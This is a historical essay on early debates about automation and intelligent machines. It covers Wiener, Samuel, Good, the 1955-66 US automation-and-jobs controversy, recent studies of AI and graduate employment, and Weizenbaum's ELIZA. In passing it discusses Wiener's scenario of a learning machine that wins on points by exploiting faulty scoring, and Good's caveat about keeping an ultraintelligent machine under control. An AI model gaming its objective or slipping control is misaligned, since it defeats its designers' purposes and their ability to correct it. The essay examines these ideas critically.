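The book explains more clearly than the paper why goals go wrong. People usually get what they want by feedback, turning back when a step hasn't brought them closer, so they can start with a vague goal and correct it on the way. If a designer builds the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the designer has to get the whole goal right in advance. Wiener argued that in the past people could get away with a poor understanding of their own purposes because they lacked the power to carry them out completely. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless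 it had a handle he could use to take over.

Some engineers hoped that "failsafe" devices would prevent disasters, including an accidental nuclear war. A failsafe device makes a machine fail harmlessly, so that a broken pump, for instance, empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought this was useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little value against those nobody had recognised. Engineers have to know that a pump can explode before they can design it to empty itself. He concluded that such devices might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but could not be sufficient.

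Wiener was much less careful about what governments were doing. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and the Soviet Union were "toying with" using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. His not knowing of contrary evidence was hardly a reason to believe this, particularly when the subject was secret. He was more perceptive about why officials might want such a machine. A person facing a terrible decision would like to shift the responsibility, and it is convenient to shift it to a device that nobody fully understands but everyone supposes to be objective.

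Wiener's remedy was to divide the work between machines and people, with people handling vague ideas and judging results. One of his examples was machine translation. A learning machine needs a test of success, but he doubted that anyone could write complete rules for a good translation. He suggested that one machine translate an English text into Danish, a second translate it back, and a person judge whether the result meant the same as the original. He recognised that this test was necessary but might not be sufficient, because the two machines could make matching errors that left the English intact even though no Dane could have understood the Danish.

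### The three fears in *Fortune*

Gilbert Burck's October 1964 article brought the dispute to business readers. He described three fears about computers. The first was that they would cause intolerable unemployment, which he thought an earlier article in the series had answered. The second was that they would become so intelligent and creative that most people would have a humiliatingly inferior place in the world. The third was that people would hand over important decisions, including moral ones, to computers because they made some decisions so neatly.

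Burck used Samuel to answer the second fear. Samuel expected that within twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. He also expected programs to modify their own rules and even to instruct one machine to design a more powerful one. But he argued that no machine could do any of this until people had shown it how, and that showing it required a higher order of understanding than the machine would have. He concluded that people would necessarily remain superior to the machines.

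Samuel's own program makes this doubtful. His understanding of checkers didn't give him an advantage over the program, at least while it was beating him. He also understood how to make a program learn, but that is a different kind of knowledge and doesn't obviously guarantee control over what the program learns.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had already built the Perceptron, a device that learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening the connections that had produced correct answers. Samuel thought building anything like a whole brain this way was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

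Burck supported Samuel with other people's estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a brain cell and 1 cent a connection. By Burck's figures, however, ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and their connections, at an average of 100 per cell, would cost $10 billion. The total of $10.5 billion is about a hundred-millionth of what he printed. Samuel's better reason for doubt was that nobody knew how the brain's cells were connected.

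On the third fear, Burck quoted an article in *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They gave the example of a computer that plots a new highway's route from physical measurements, without regard to whether the road will be ugly. They also worried that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. They urged people not to let mechanised systems make decisions affecting others without real human involvement, at least until people knew better what they wanted from the machines.

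Burck replied that the case was one-sided and rested on supposition, though he thought only fools would ignore it. He argued that the existence of such warnings was evidence that people would probably heed them. This argument is poor, because people have often ignored warnings. He also argued that a company that let a computer do its thinking would soon lose out to smarter competitors. That is reasonable for a firm that can lose money and learn from it, but competition offers no protection in a nuclear war, where nobody would get a second chance.

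Burck also thought that if the second fear came true, the third would no longer matter in practice, since a computer with more brainpower than people would also have better judgement. Wiener's war game is an objection to this, because a very capable program could find an excellent way to win on points without correcting any fault in the scoring.

In the same article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He was worried because a computer's intelligence does not grow as a person's does, has no emotional basis, and works only on the problem that someone has given it. A human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, while a computer is reliable only in situations that its programmer anticipated. Neisser was worried by much the same lack of a will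 that Samuel had found reassuring.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

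Samuel had already accepted that one machine might design a more powerful one, as long as people showed it how. Good's argument suggests that people would have to show it only once. After that, the machine would understand machine design better than they did, and Samuel would no longer have a reason to expect people to stay ahead.

Whether the explosion would follow depends on how hard each improvement is, though Good thought it unquestionably would. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on an invented scale. If each machine designs a successor that is 50% more able, the next three score 150, 225 and about 338, and the growth never stops. If the first improvement is 50 points and each later one is half as large as the one before, the next three score 150, 175 and 187.5, and no machine ever reaches 200. Good's definition doesn't determine which of these would happen.

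Good (1962) had earlier written that it was not easy to see where "the saturation point" would be. He thought this depended heavily on whether people could learn to program computers in ordinary typed language. He suggested that if programming was not enough, engineers might need to build machines structured somewhat like the brain, including networks that looked random. This was close to the exception that Samuel had considered very unlikely.

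Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he wasn't asking for caution. He only briefly mentioned the condition that the machine be docile, and did not explain how to meet it. Wiener had spent much of his 1960 paper on that problem. He doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and this doubt applies more directly to Good's machine than to anything that existed in 1960.

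### Samuel's comments of 1981

In January 1981 Pesi Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh who was editing Wiener's collected works, sent Samuel some material about Wiener's early-1950s paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel replied on 4 March that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented that Wiener's old paper was level-headed. Wiener had written there that the dangers of machines were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will, and Samuel thought this was still right. But he wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

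The contrast between a calm early Wiener and a frightened later one fits that paper better than it fits his life. He warned in 1949 that learning machines might defy people's wishes, and in 1950 he forecast mass unemployment. The sentence about human stupidity is also consistent with the 1960 paper, since a general who lets a machine fight for points has built his own mistake into it.

Samuel argued that the fears were unjustified because computers had contributed a great deal to human progress, but Wiener had never ruled that out. No machine had started a nuclear war by 1981, but Wiener had described what might happen if governments let learning machines decide when to launch. If no government had done so, the absence of a nuclear war couldn't show whether he was right.

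Samuel conceded that computers had exceeded expectations. He explained that Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because Wiener believed computers would always be severely limited by their "spatial inferiority", meaning that their parts were much bulkier than brain cells. By 1981 engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a one-centimetre-square chip. Computers had succeeded most at storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond them, while the automatic factory he had expected was still incomplete.

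Samuel still held that Wiener's calm conclusion was valid, even though the limit on which he thought it rested had become much less severe. The same computer file contains what appear to be discarded drafts of Samuel's comments. In one, he wrote that he feared Wiener's obsession with the dangers would "have been greatly increased" if Wiener had foreseen these developments.

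## The American alarm over automation and jobs, 1955 to 1966

The automatic factory alarmed American trade unions in the mid-1950s, though Samuel still considered it incomplete in 1981. Between 1955 and 1966, Congress held hearings on automation and passed a law to retrain workers, and a national commission studied the subject for a year. Most of the machines that caused the alarm were much simpler than Samuel's checkers program, and none of them learned.

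### Transfer lines, taped tools and office computers

An engine block starts as a rough iron casting, which dozens of tools have to drill, bore and mill. In an older plant, an operator lifted the block into each machine, clamped it, ran the tool and passed the block on. A transfer line joined the machines and carried the block to each station, clamped it, ran the tools to a set depth, and moved the block on once switches showed that the tools had withdrawn. The line replaced the people who loaded and ran the machines, though it still needed others to change worn tools and repair faults.

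When Wiener told Reuther in 1949 that the car assembly line could run without workers, he had written little about how a machine would move and position solid parts. The transfer line moved and positioned some parts without a computer, because engineers built each line around a single part. The line could make nothing else, so it was profitable only when a company wanted that part in huge numbers.

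Numerically controlled tools suited smaller batches. A machinist normally read a drawing and turned handwheels to guide the cutter. In 1952, engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine that took the cutter's positions from a punched tape and used motors with feedback to move the cutter to them. Some of the machinist's skill passed to the person who prepared the tape.

Office computers took over clerks' arithmetic. To calculate a worker's pay, a clerk multiplied hours by the hourly rate, subtracted tax and other deductions, and wrote up the result. A computer could do this for the whole payroll, but clerks still had to punch the hours into cards.

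### Reuther before Congress

In October 1955, a subcommittee led by Wright Patman, a congressman from Texas, heard evidence that the Joint Committee on the Economic Report published as *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). Reuther now led the Congress of Industrial Organizations as well as the car workers' union. According to Time's *Automation*, he described an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once needed 117. He expected electronic controls to run "entire plants, offices or departments" one day, and warned that without government planning the country would drift into mass unemployment.

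The line in Reuther's example had lost 76 of its 117 jobs, or 65 per cent. To keep all 117 people on such lines, the company would have had to sell nearly three times as many engines, which was unlikely. The example is good evidence about one kind of work, but it doesn't show how many jobs the whole economy would lose, since the 76 workers might find work elsewhere.

Benjamin Fairless, recently retired as head of U.S. Steel, answered for industry. Time quoted his estimate that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908, at 1955 wages, would cost more than $65,000. At that price hardly anyone could buy one, so there would be few jobs in Detroit, the oilfields or the steel mills. Fairless called the case against automation "vicious propaganda". But his comparison covers 47 years, and Reuther was worried about what would happen to people over the next few years.

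Reuther had not asked anyone to stop, either. The subcommittee sent its findings to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report (1955) on 25 November. It reported with satisfaction that "not a single witness raised a voice in opposition to automation", including the witnesses from organised labour. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* reprints the passage. The dispute was over whether government should plan for the change. Unemployment averaged 4.4 per cent in 1955 and 4.1 per cent in 1956, so Congress was under little pressure to act.

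### Recession and retraining

The alarm came from a run of recessions. Unemployment averaged 2.9 per cent in 1953. After the recession of 1954 its annual average never fell below 4.1 per cent, and after the recession of 1958 it never fell below 5.5. Another recession began in April 1960, and by May 1961 the monthly rate had reached 7.1 per cent. Because each recovery left more people out of work than the one before, it was natural to suspect a permanent cause, and automation was the obvious candidate.

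In his speech of 25 May 1961 proposing to send people to the Moon, President Kennedy also proposed training or retraining several hundred thousand workers over four years. The aim was to replace "skills made obsolete by automation and industrial change" with those the new processes needed (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2014). In March 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for courses and living allowances for trainees.

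Retraining reduces unemployment if employers have vacancies they cannot fill. Suppose that 100 people want work and employers have 94 jobs, four of them empty because nobody has the right skills. Training four people cuts unemployment from ten to six. Further training can only change which six people are unemployed, because there are no more jobs. So the value of the Act depended on whether the country lacked skills or jobs, which economists were already arguing about.

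### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, scientists and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum that proposed measures going far beyond retraining. The committee also sent it to the leaders of both houses of Congress and to the Secretary of Labor. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. An assistant counsel at the White House replied, and the magazine *Advertising Age* printed the full text.

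The three revolutions were in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation, which the committee argued made almost unlimited production possible with less and less human labour. People got their income mainly from jobs, so as machines took the jobs, fewer people would be able to buy what the machines made. The committee concluded that this "income-through-jobs link" was holding back production, and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

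A hypothetical town illustrates the reasoning. Its factories employ 1,000 people, who spend their wages on what the factories make. New machines then allow 200 people to make the same amount. The other 800 have no wages to spend, so goods go unsold and the factories cut production, although they could make plenty for everybody. Paying the 800 an income would allow them to buy the unsold goods.

The usual reply to Wiener, that lower costs create work elsewhere, also applies to the memorandum, since owners and customers can spend what factories save on wages. The memorandum's conclusion follows only if owners neither spend nor invest the savings, or if machines can also do the new work. The committee was relying on the second possibility, but the evidence for it in 1964 was poor. A transfer line could not make a different engine block, let alone cut hair or teach a class.

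The committee did have a good point about the statistics. The official unemployment count left out people who wanted work but had stopped looking because they thought there was none. This was most common among the young, the old and racial minorities.

For the years of transition, the committee wanted large programmes of education, housing, public transport and public works. It also wanted government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation, which Reuther had not asked for in 1955. This was a call for caution about the machines themselves, though the committee's purpose was to reduce hardship on the way to a world it welcomed.

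Some readers on the left thought the committee hadn't gone far enough. Monthly Review's reply, *Beyond Automation* (November 1964), accepted the analysis but denied that capitalism could resolve the paradox. In October, Burck had written in *Fortune* that the magazine had already answered the fear of mass unemployment.

### The National Commission

Meanwhile Congress had decided to have the subject studied. In July 1964, at hearings titled *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare heard evidence on several bills to create a commission, and Johnson signed the resulting law on 19 August. The commission's 14 members met for two days a month from January 1965. They included Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas J. Watson Jr., whose father had told Kobler that IBM's computer only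 gave scientists more time to think, joined after another member died. He dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM sold them.

In *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress (1966) separated two questions that Reuther and the Ad Hoc Committee had tended to treat as one. The Commission argued that machines eliminate jobs but not work. It agreed that machines mattered a great deal in determining which people lose their jobs, but thought total spending on goods and services mattered far more in determining how many people are out of work at any time.

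Figures in the introduction by the chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, help to explain this. He put the growth of output per hour at about 3 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent over the previous 35 years, and expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 per cent a year. If working hours stayed the same, sales would have to grow by about 5 per cent a year just to keep unemployment from rising.

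In a hypothetical labour force of 1,000, 950 people have jobs, so unemployment is 5 per cent. A year later the labour force is 1,019. If output grows by 5 per cent, employers need about 968 workers, and unemployment stays at 5 per cent. If output grows by only 3.5 per cent, they need about 955, and unemployment rises to 6.3 per cent. The machines are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much people, companies and governments buy.

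The same arithmetic could be used to blame the machines, since slower productivity growth would also have kept unemployment down, but slower growth would have left people poorer. The Commission preferred to blame the cause that government could change by cutting taxes or spending more, without giving up the extra output. It saw no sign that over the next ten years productivity would grow too fast for sensible policy to keep up.

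The Commission did not think higher demand would be enough. It recommended that government become an "employer of last resort" for people no one else would hire, and that it guarantee families a minimum income. It also wanted extra schooling for children in poor districts, a national computerised system for matching people with vacancies, and a permanent programme to help families who had to move from declining areas.

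The reason for the income floor was different from the Ad Hoc Committee's, although the floor looks like a concession to the committee. The committee wanted an income for people whose labor was no longer needed. Bowen pointed out that nearly 35 million Americans had been poor in 1963, and that about half of them lived in families whose breadwinner worked full-time. Neither full employment nor stopping the machines would have lifted those families out of poverty. Bowen disagreed outright with the committee about slowing down. In his introduction, which was not formally part of the report, he wrote, "There should be no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement".

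### Displaced people and places

Critics had attacked the weak-demand theory before the Commission reported. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, attacked the version held by the President's Council of Economic Advisers. He wrote that output had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without producing jobs for "the displaced, the young, the unskilled". He thought mature industries such as cars, steel, food-processing and clothing would never sell enough extra goods to rehire the workers they had let go.

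Bowen gave examples that fit this view. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and Appalachia had not recovered. Cotton-picking machines and other farm technology had pushed many Black families off the land and into the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have taken. Even after two good years, factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

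If Seligman was right, a boom would not help these groups. A boom did come, so his claim can be tested against the official rates below, which are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in per cent.

| Year | All workers | Nonwhite workers | Aged 16 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| 1958 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| 1961 | 6.7 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| 1964 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 16.2 |
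| 1966 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Unemployment among nonwhite workers almost halved between 1961 and 1969, so higher demand did help people whom Seligman had expected it to miss. But their unemployment rate was about twice that of white workers in both years. Teenage unemployment fell less and was still higher in 1969 than in 1955. The Commission correctly predicted how many people would be out of work, though its critics were partly right about which groups they would come from. These figures don't measure pay or count miners who gave up looking for work.

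The memorandum was a poor forecast of the following years. The number of Americans in civilian jobs rose by more than eight million between 1964 and 1969, while companies went on buying computers and automatic machinery. Reuther's warning is harder to call wrong because he said mass unemployment would come if the government did nothing, and the government did cut taxes and pay for retraining. But it cut taxes to raise demand, which was not the planning for automation he had asked for.

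The Vietnam War may account for a good part of the fall in unemployment after 1965. The armed forces grew by about 800,000 between 1964 and 1968, around 1 per cent of the labour force, and military orders created jobs at home. This doesn't support the theory that machines had made workers unnecessary, since employers hired people to fill the orders. But it is unclear whether peacetime policy alone could have brought unemployment so low.

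### How the alarm faded

The simplest explanation for the end of the alarm is that people could get jobs. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming when Congress set up the Commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Unemployment was about 5 per cent then and, according to Conversable Economist, 3.8 per cent when the report appeared 18 months later.

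Bowen wrote in his introduction that public concerns had changed since 1964 and that people now worried about inflation. He insisted that the basic issues were as urgent as ever, but fewer people had a personal reason to agree. Nobody had shown that the machines were harmless to the people they displaced, and the order of events suggests that the public had been alarmed about unemployment and had blamed the machines for it.

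### The same question about AI

Americans are again arguing about whether machines are taking jobs, and this time the worry is about young graduates in office jobs. Some of the people building the technology now share that worry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, sounds more like Fairless and calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

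The most discussed evidence of harm comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others.

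Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young workers, though the young were not losing jobs more often. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in their sample than in national surveys. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, employment among young workers had fallen about 18 percentage points further in the most exposed. After they adjusted for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 8 points, with a margin of error from about 19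 points lower to 3 points higher. Most of the reduction came from adjusting for the share of graduates. Graduates may be having a hard time for some other reason, but AI may also affect their work most, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, focusing on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months, they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They also checked whether these graduates had fared worse than older graduates and young people without degrees, who live through the same economy.

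They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. They then counted as unemployed the people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whose omission the Ad Hoc Committee had complained about in 1964. This raised graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The two results can both be true. A graduate who would once have become a programmer but now works in a warehouse reduces employment in the exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. AI might therefore be leaving graduates with worse jobs, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure. A household survey also reaches relatively few new graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

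Census Bureau data give the payroll study some support. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that higher exposure to AI went with lower early-career employment and fewer hires in most sectors. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, which is suspiciously fast because few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then. Some of the trends had also already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

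Remote work is the main rival explanation, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home, and managers may not want to train beginners at a distance. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Harvard economist David Deming doubts that AI is to blame. It gives an unemployment rate of 5.7 per cent for recent graduates in June, against 4.1 per cent for all workers. One engineering graduate had sent about 450 applications and received no offers, which is compatible with either explanation.

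Newer work from outside the United States is no more decisive. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises an International Monetary Fund study from October that covers 110 economies. The study found a relative fall in job advertisements for exposed occupations, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts. In the same month, German researchers found that young workers in exposed jobs had done slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers attributed it mainly to the recession.

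Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, but more for beginners. In an experiment, each manager then considered a lasting need for extra staff. Half read that the work was standardised, and half that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These answers are only intentions, but they raise a problem that wouldn't show up in unemployment figures for years. Firms still want people with judgement, but many of those people learned it by first doing the standardised work that firms may now give to AI instead of beginners.

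## Joseph Weizenbaum and the ELIZA program, 1966 to 1976

In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published *ELIZA*, a paper describing a program of the same name that held conversations in English. Weizenbaum (1966) named the program after the heroine of *Pygmalion* because its users could gradually improve its speech. They typed messages on a typewriter linked to a shared computer, and the program's answers appeared on the same typewriter.

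Weizenbaum wrote his 1966 paper on ELIZA partly to make the program less impressive. He wrote that once a clever program is explained, "its magic crumbles away", and people think they could have written it themselves. But ELIZA continued to impress people. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should never give certain tasks to computers, however well computers could do them.

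### How ELIZA produced its answers

ELIZA followed a script, a list of keywords with rules for each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mainly encourages patients to keep talking by restating what they say.

If a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people often say it with somebody specific in mind, so the program could ask, "Can you think of anyone in particular?" The words "computer" and "machine" had the highest rank in the script, and the first answer listed for them was "Do computers worry you?"

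The paper's sample conversation includes the message "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program found no keyword before the comma, so it discarded "Well". It then changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", giving "your boyfriend made you come here". The first rule for the keyword "my" looked for "your" followed by a word on a list of family members, and it failed because "boyfriend" was not on the list. The second rule matched any sentence containing "your" and split it into the words before "your", the word itself and the words after it. A template put "your" in front of the last part, and the program typed "Your boyfriend made you come here". The next time this rule applied, the program would use the next template, which began "Why do you say your", to avoid repeating itself immediately.

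The program also stored a reworded copy of the sentence. Twelve messages later, the user typed only "Bullies", which contained no keyword. The program usually answered such messages with a stock remark such as "Please go on", but sometimes it used a stored sentence instead. Here it asked whether that had anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". The program had no information about bullies or the boyfriend, and could have asked the same question after any other message without a keyword, but the exchange looks as if a therapist has noticed a connection between the two.

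Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought a better test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard. A person who said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife might be divorced or widowed, but ELIZA discarded most of what people typed and could not infer this.

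### The secretary and the psychiatrists

In the best-known story about ELIZA, which Weizenbaum told in his 1976 book, his secretary had watched him work on the program for months before trying it herself. After a few exchanges, she asked him to leave the room. Stout (1996), in a review of the book, notes that she knew ELIZA was a machine. The programmer Richard Wallace, quoted on a Seton Hill University web page, gives another version, in which Weizenbaum tells his secretary that he can read the logs of every conversation, and she is outraged. Wallace seems to have combined two stories, because the book separately describes people accusing Weizenbaum of spying when he suggested recording what they typed.

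Both stories depend on Weizenbaum's memory of events about ten years earlier. The 1966 paper doesn't mention them, though it reports that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The secretary's request is also weak evidence that she thought the program understood her, since many people would rather not have their employer read over their shoulder, whatever they are typing. Later accounts generalize the story, as in the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

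Better evidence comes from psychology experiments that researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard ran with ELIZA in the late 1960s. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel kept transcripts, which scholars recently found in his papers. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) cites a study of this material, which finds that people worked to make sense of the program's replies and felt they were having an authentic conversation.

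In 1966 Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on an earlier programming project, published an article with two colleagues about a psychotherapy program similar to ELIZA. They suggested that, if the program proved beneficial, a shared computer could treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. They expected human therapists to help design and run the system. Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must share in the patient's experience to some extent, and he was shocked that a psychiatrist could think otherwise.

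The blog post *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation* quotes Weizenbaum's statement in the book that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is too strong for what he had observed. The secretary knew what she was using, and Shrager points out that people constantly supply meanings a speaker may not have intended, since they couldn't hold an ordinary conversation otherwise. This makes the reaction seem less strange, but it also means a better-informed public might still react the same way.

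### Deciding and choosing

*Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. For Weizenbaum, deciding means calculating an answer from rules and data, which a computer can do, while choosing requires judgement about what matters. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* summarises his view as being that only people choose, using insight and the wisdom of their culture.

Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients, whose chances of survival are 60 and 40 per cent. If the rule is to admit the patient more likely to survive, a computer can decide who gets the bed. But somebody first had to choose survival as the criterion, rather than pain or the number of children who depend on the patient. The fear expressed in *Fortune* in 1964, that people would hand moral decisions to computers, was about choices like this.

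The distinction is less clear if a program learns from thousands of past admissions which considerations doctors weighed. The program would produce an answer even though no one had written the rule. Weizenbaum's argument had to allow for this, because he wrote in the book that he could see no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer could not grow up as a person among other people, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns.

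Weizenbaum therefore objected even to machines that gave the right answers. In a debate, McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's laboratory for it, asked him what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was that there was nothing. Weizenbaum replied in the book that a computer might reach correct verdicts, but on a basis that no human being should accept.

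In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum explained his objection to automated therapy more fully. He argued that a surgeon has to treat a patient partly as an object in order to cut, but should not lose sight of the whole person, and that the patient should never have to see himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum feared that a patient whose therapist was a computer would come to see himself that way, but he had no evidence from patients who had used such a system. If he was right, a programme could harm patients even if it relieved their symptoms.

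### The research he wanted scientists to give up

RAND's review *A Computer and Its Man* says Weizenbaum wrote his book to show that computers should not do certain things and that scientists should not do certain research. He asked scientists to refrain from two kinds of work. The first, which he called obscene, included connecting an animal's brain to a computer and any project to replace people in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The second was research with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, especially if it met no pressing human need.

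His main example of the second was automatic speech recognition. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was funding the research and had helped to fund ELIZA. Weizenbaum thought the department saw the project as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". Other computer scientists took up this objection to military work from 1979. He also expected governments to use the technology for eavesdropping. He cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency intercepted virtually all cable and telex traffic and sorted it by computer. He believed only technical limits protected telephone calls.

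Weizenbaum was right that governments would want speech recognition. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA was turning recorded phone calls into searchable text. But Weizenbaum gave little weight to the technology's beneficial uses, such as letting people who cannot use their hands write and operate a computer. His rule would also require scientists to judge effects that, by definition, they cannot fully foresee.

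Weizenbaum wrote that people do not need "expert" guidance on moral questions. He wanted scientists to examine their own work and did not ask for a law or a committee to enforce his views. Wiener had taken much the same position when he refused to help a missile builder.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy called his review "An Unreasonable Book", and it later became the first piece in his collection *Defending AI Research*. A draft was circulating among computer scientists by March 1976. The draft linked Weizenbaum's book to the "new left" and to arguments over academic appointments at MIT. It also accused him of believing that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, that science had given people a wrong view of life, and that certain people and institutions were bad.

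Weizenbaum answered on 16 April. He called the remark about appointments "bizarre and absurd" and quoted his own statement that he saw no limit to machine intelligence. He wrote that he objected to treating science, or any other system of thought, as the only legitimate view of the world, though not to science itself, and asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was.

Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) agreed to drop or clarify the sentence about the new left and to rephrase the one about academic politics. He admitted he had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge and now called it the main reliable source of general knowledge, though he was not satisfied with that either. He still complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and contradicted them elsewhere, which made his position hard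 to determine.

McCarthy also disputed the claim that computers must remain alien because their experience differs from people's. He argued that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like those of other people. The example shows that people can do without a lot of sensory experience. But a deaf and blind child still has a human body and people who care for it, so the example doesn't show that a computer could do without human experience altogether.

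Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed less about computer psychotherapy than their tone suggests. McCarthy knew of no program he would support and thought work on a computer therapist was premature until scientists understood the mind better. But he did not think such research was immoral, and he proposed testing any future system as doctors test a treatment, for whether it worked and what side effects it had. Weizenbaum had compared machine therapy to lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy replied that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of the personality, it is not a cure, so a proper test would reject it.

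McCarthy's proposal has the advantage that evidence could settle some of the dispute. But a trial finds only the harms its designers measure. A questionnaire about depression would not detect a change in how patients thought of themselves, and a trial with a few hundred patients could not show how a whole society's idea of a person might change, which Weizenbaum feared most.

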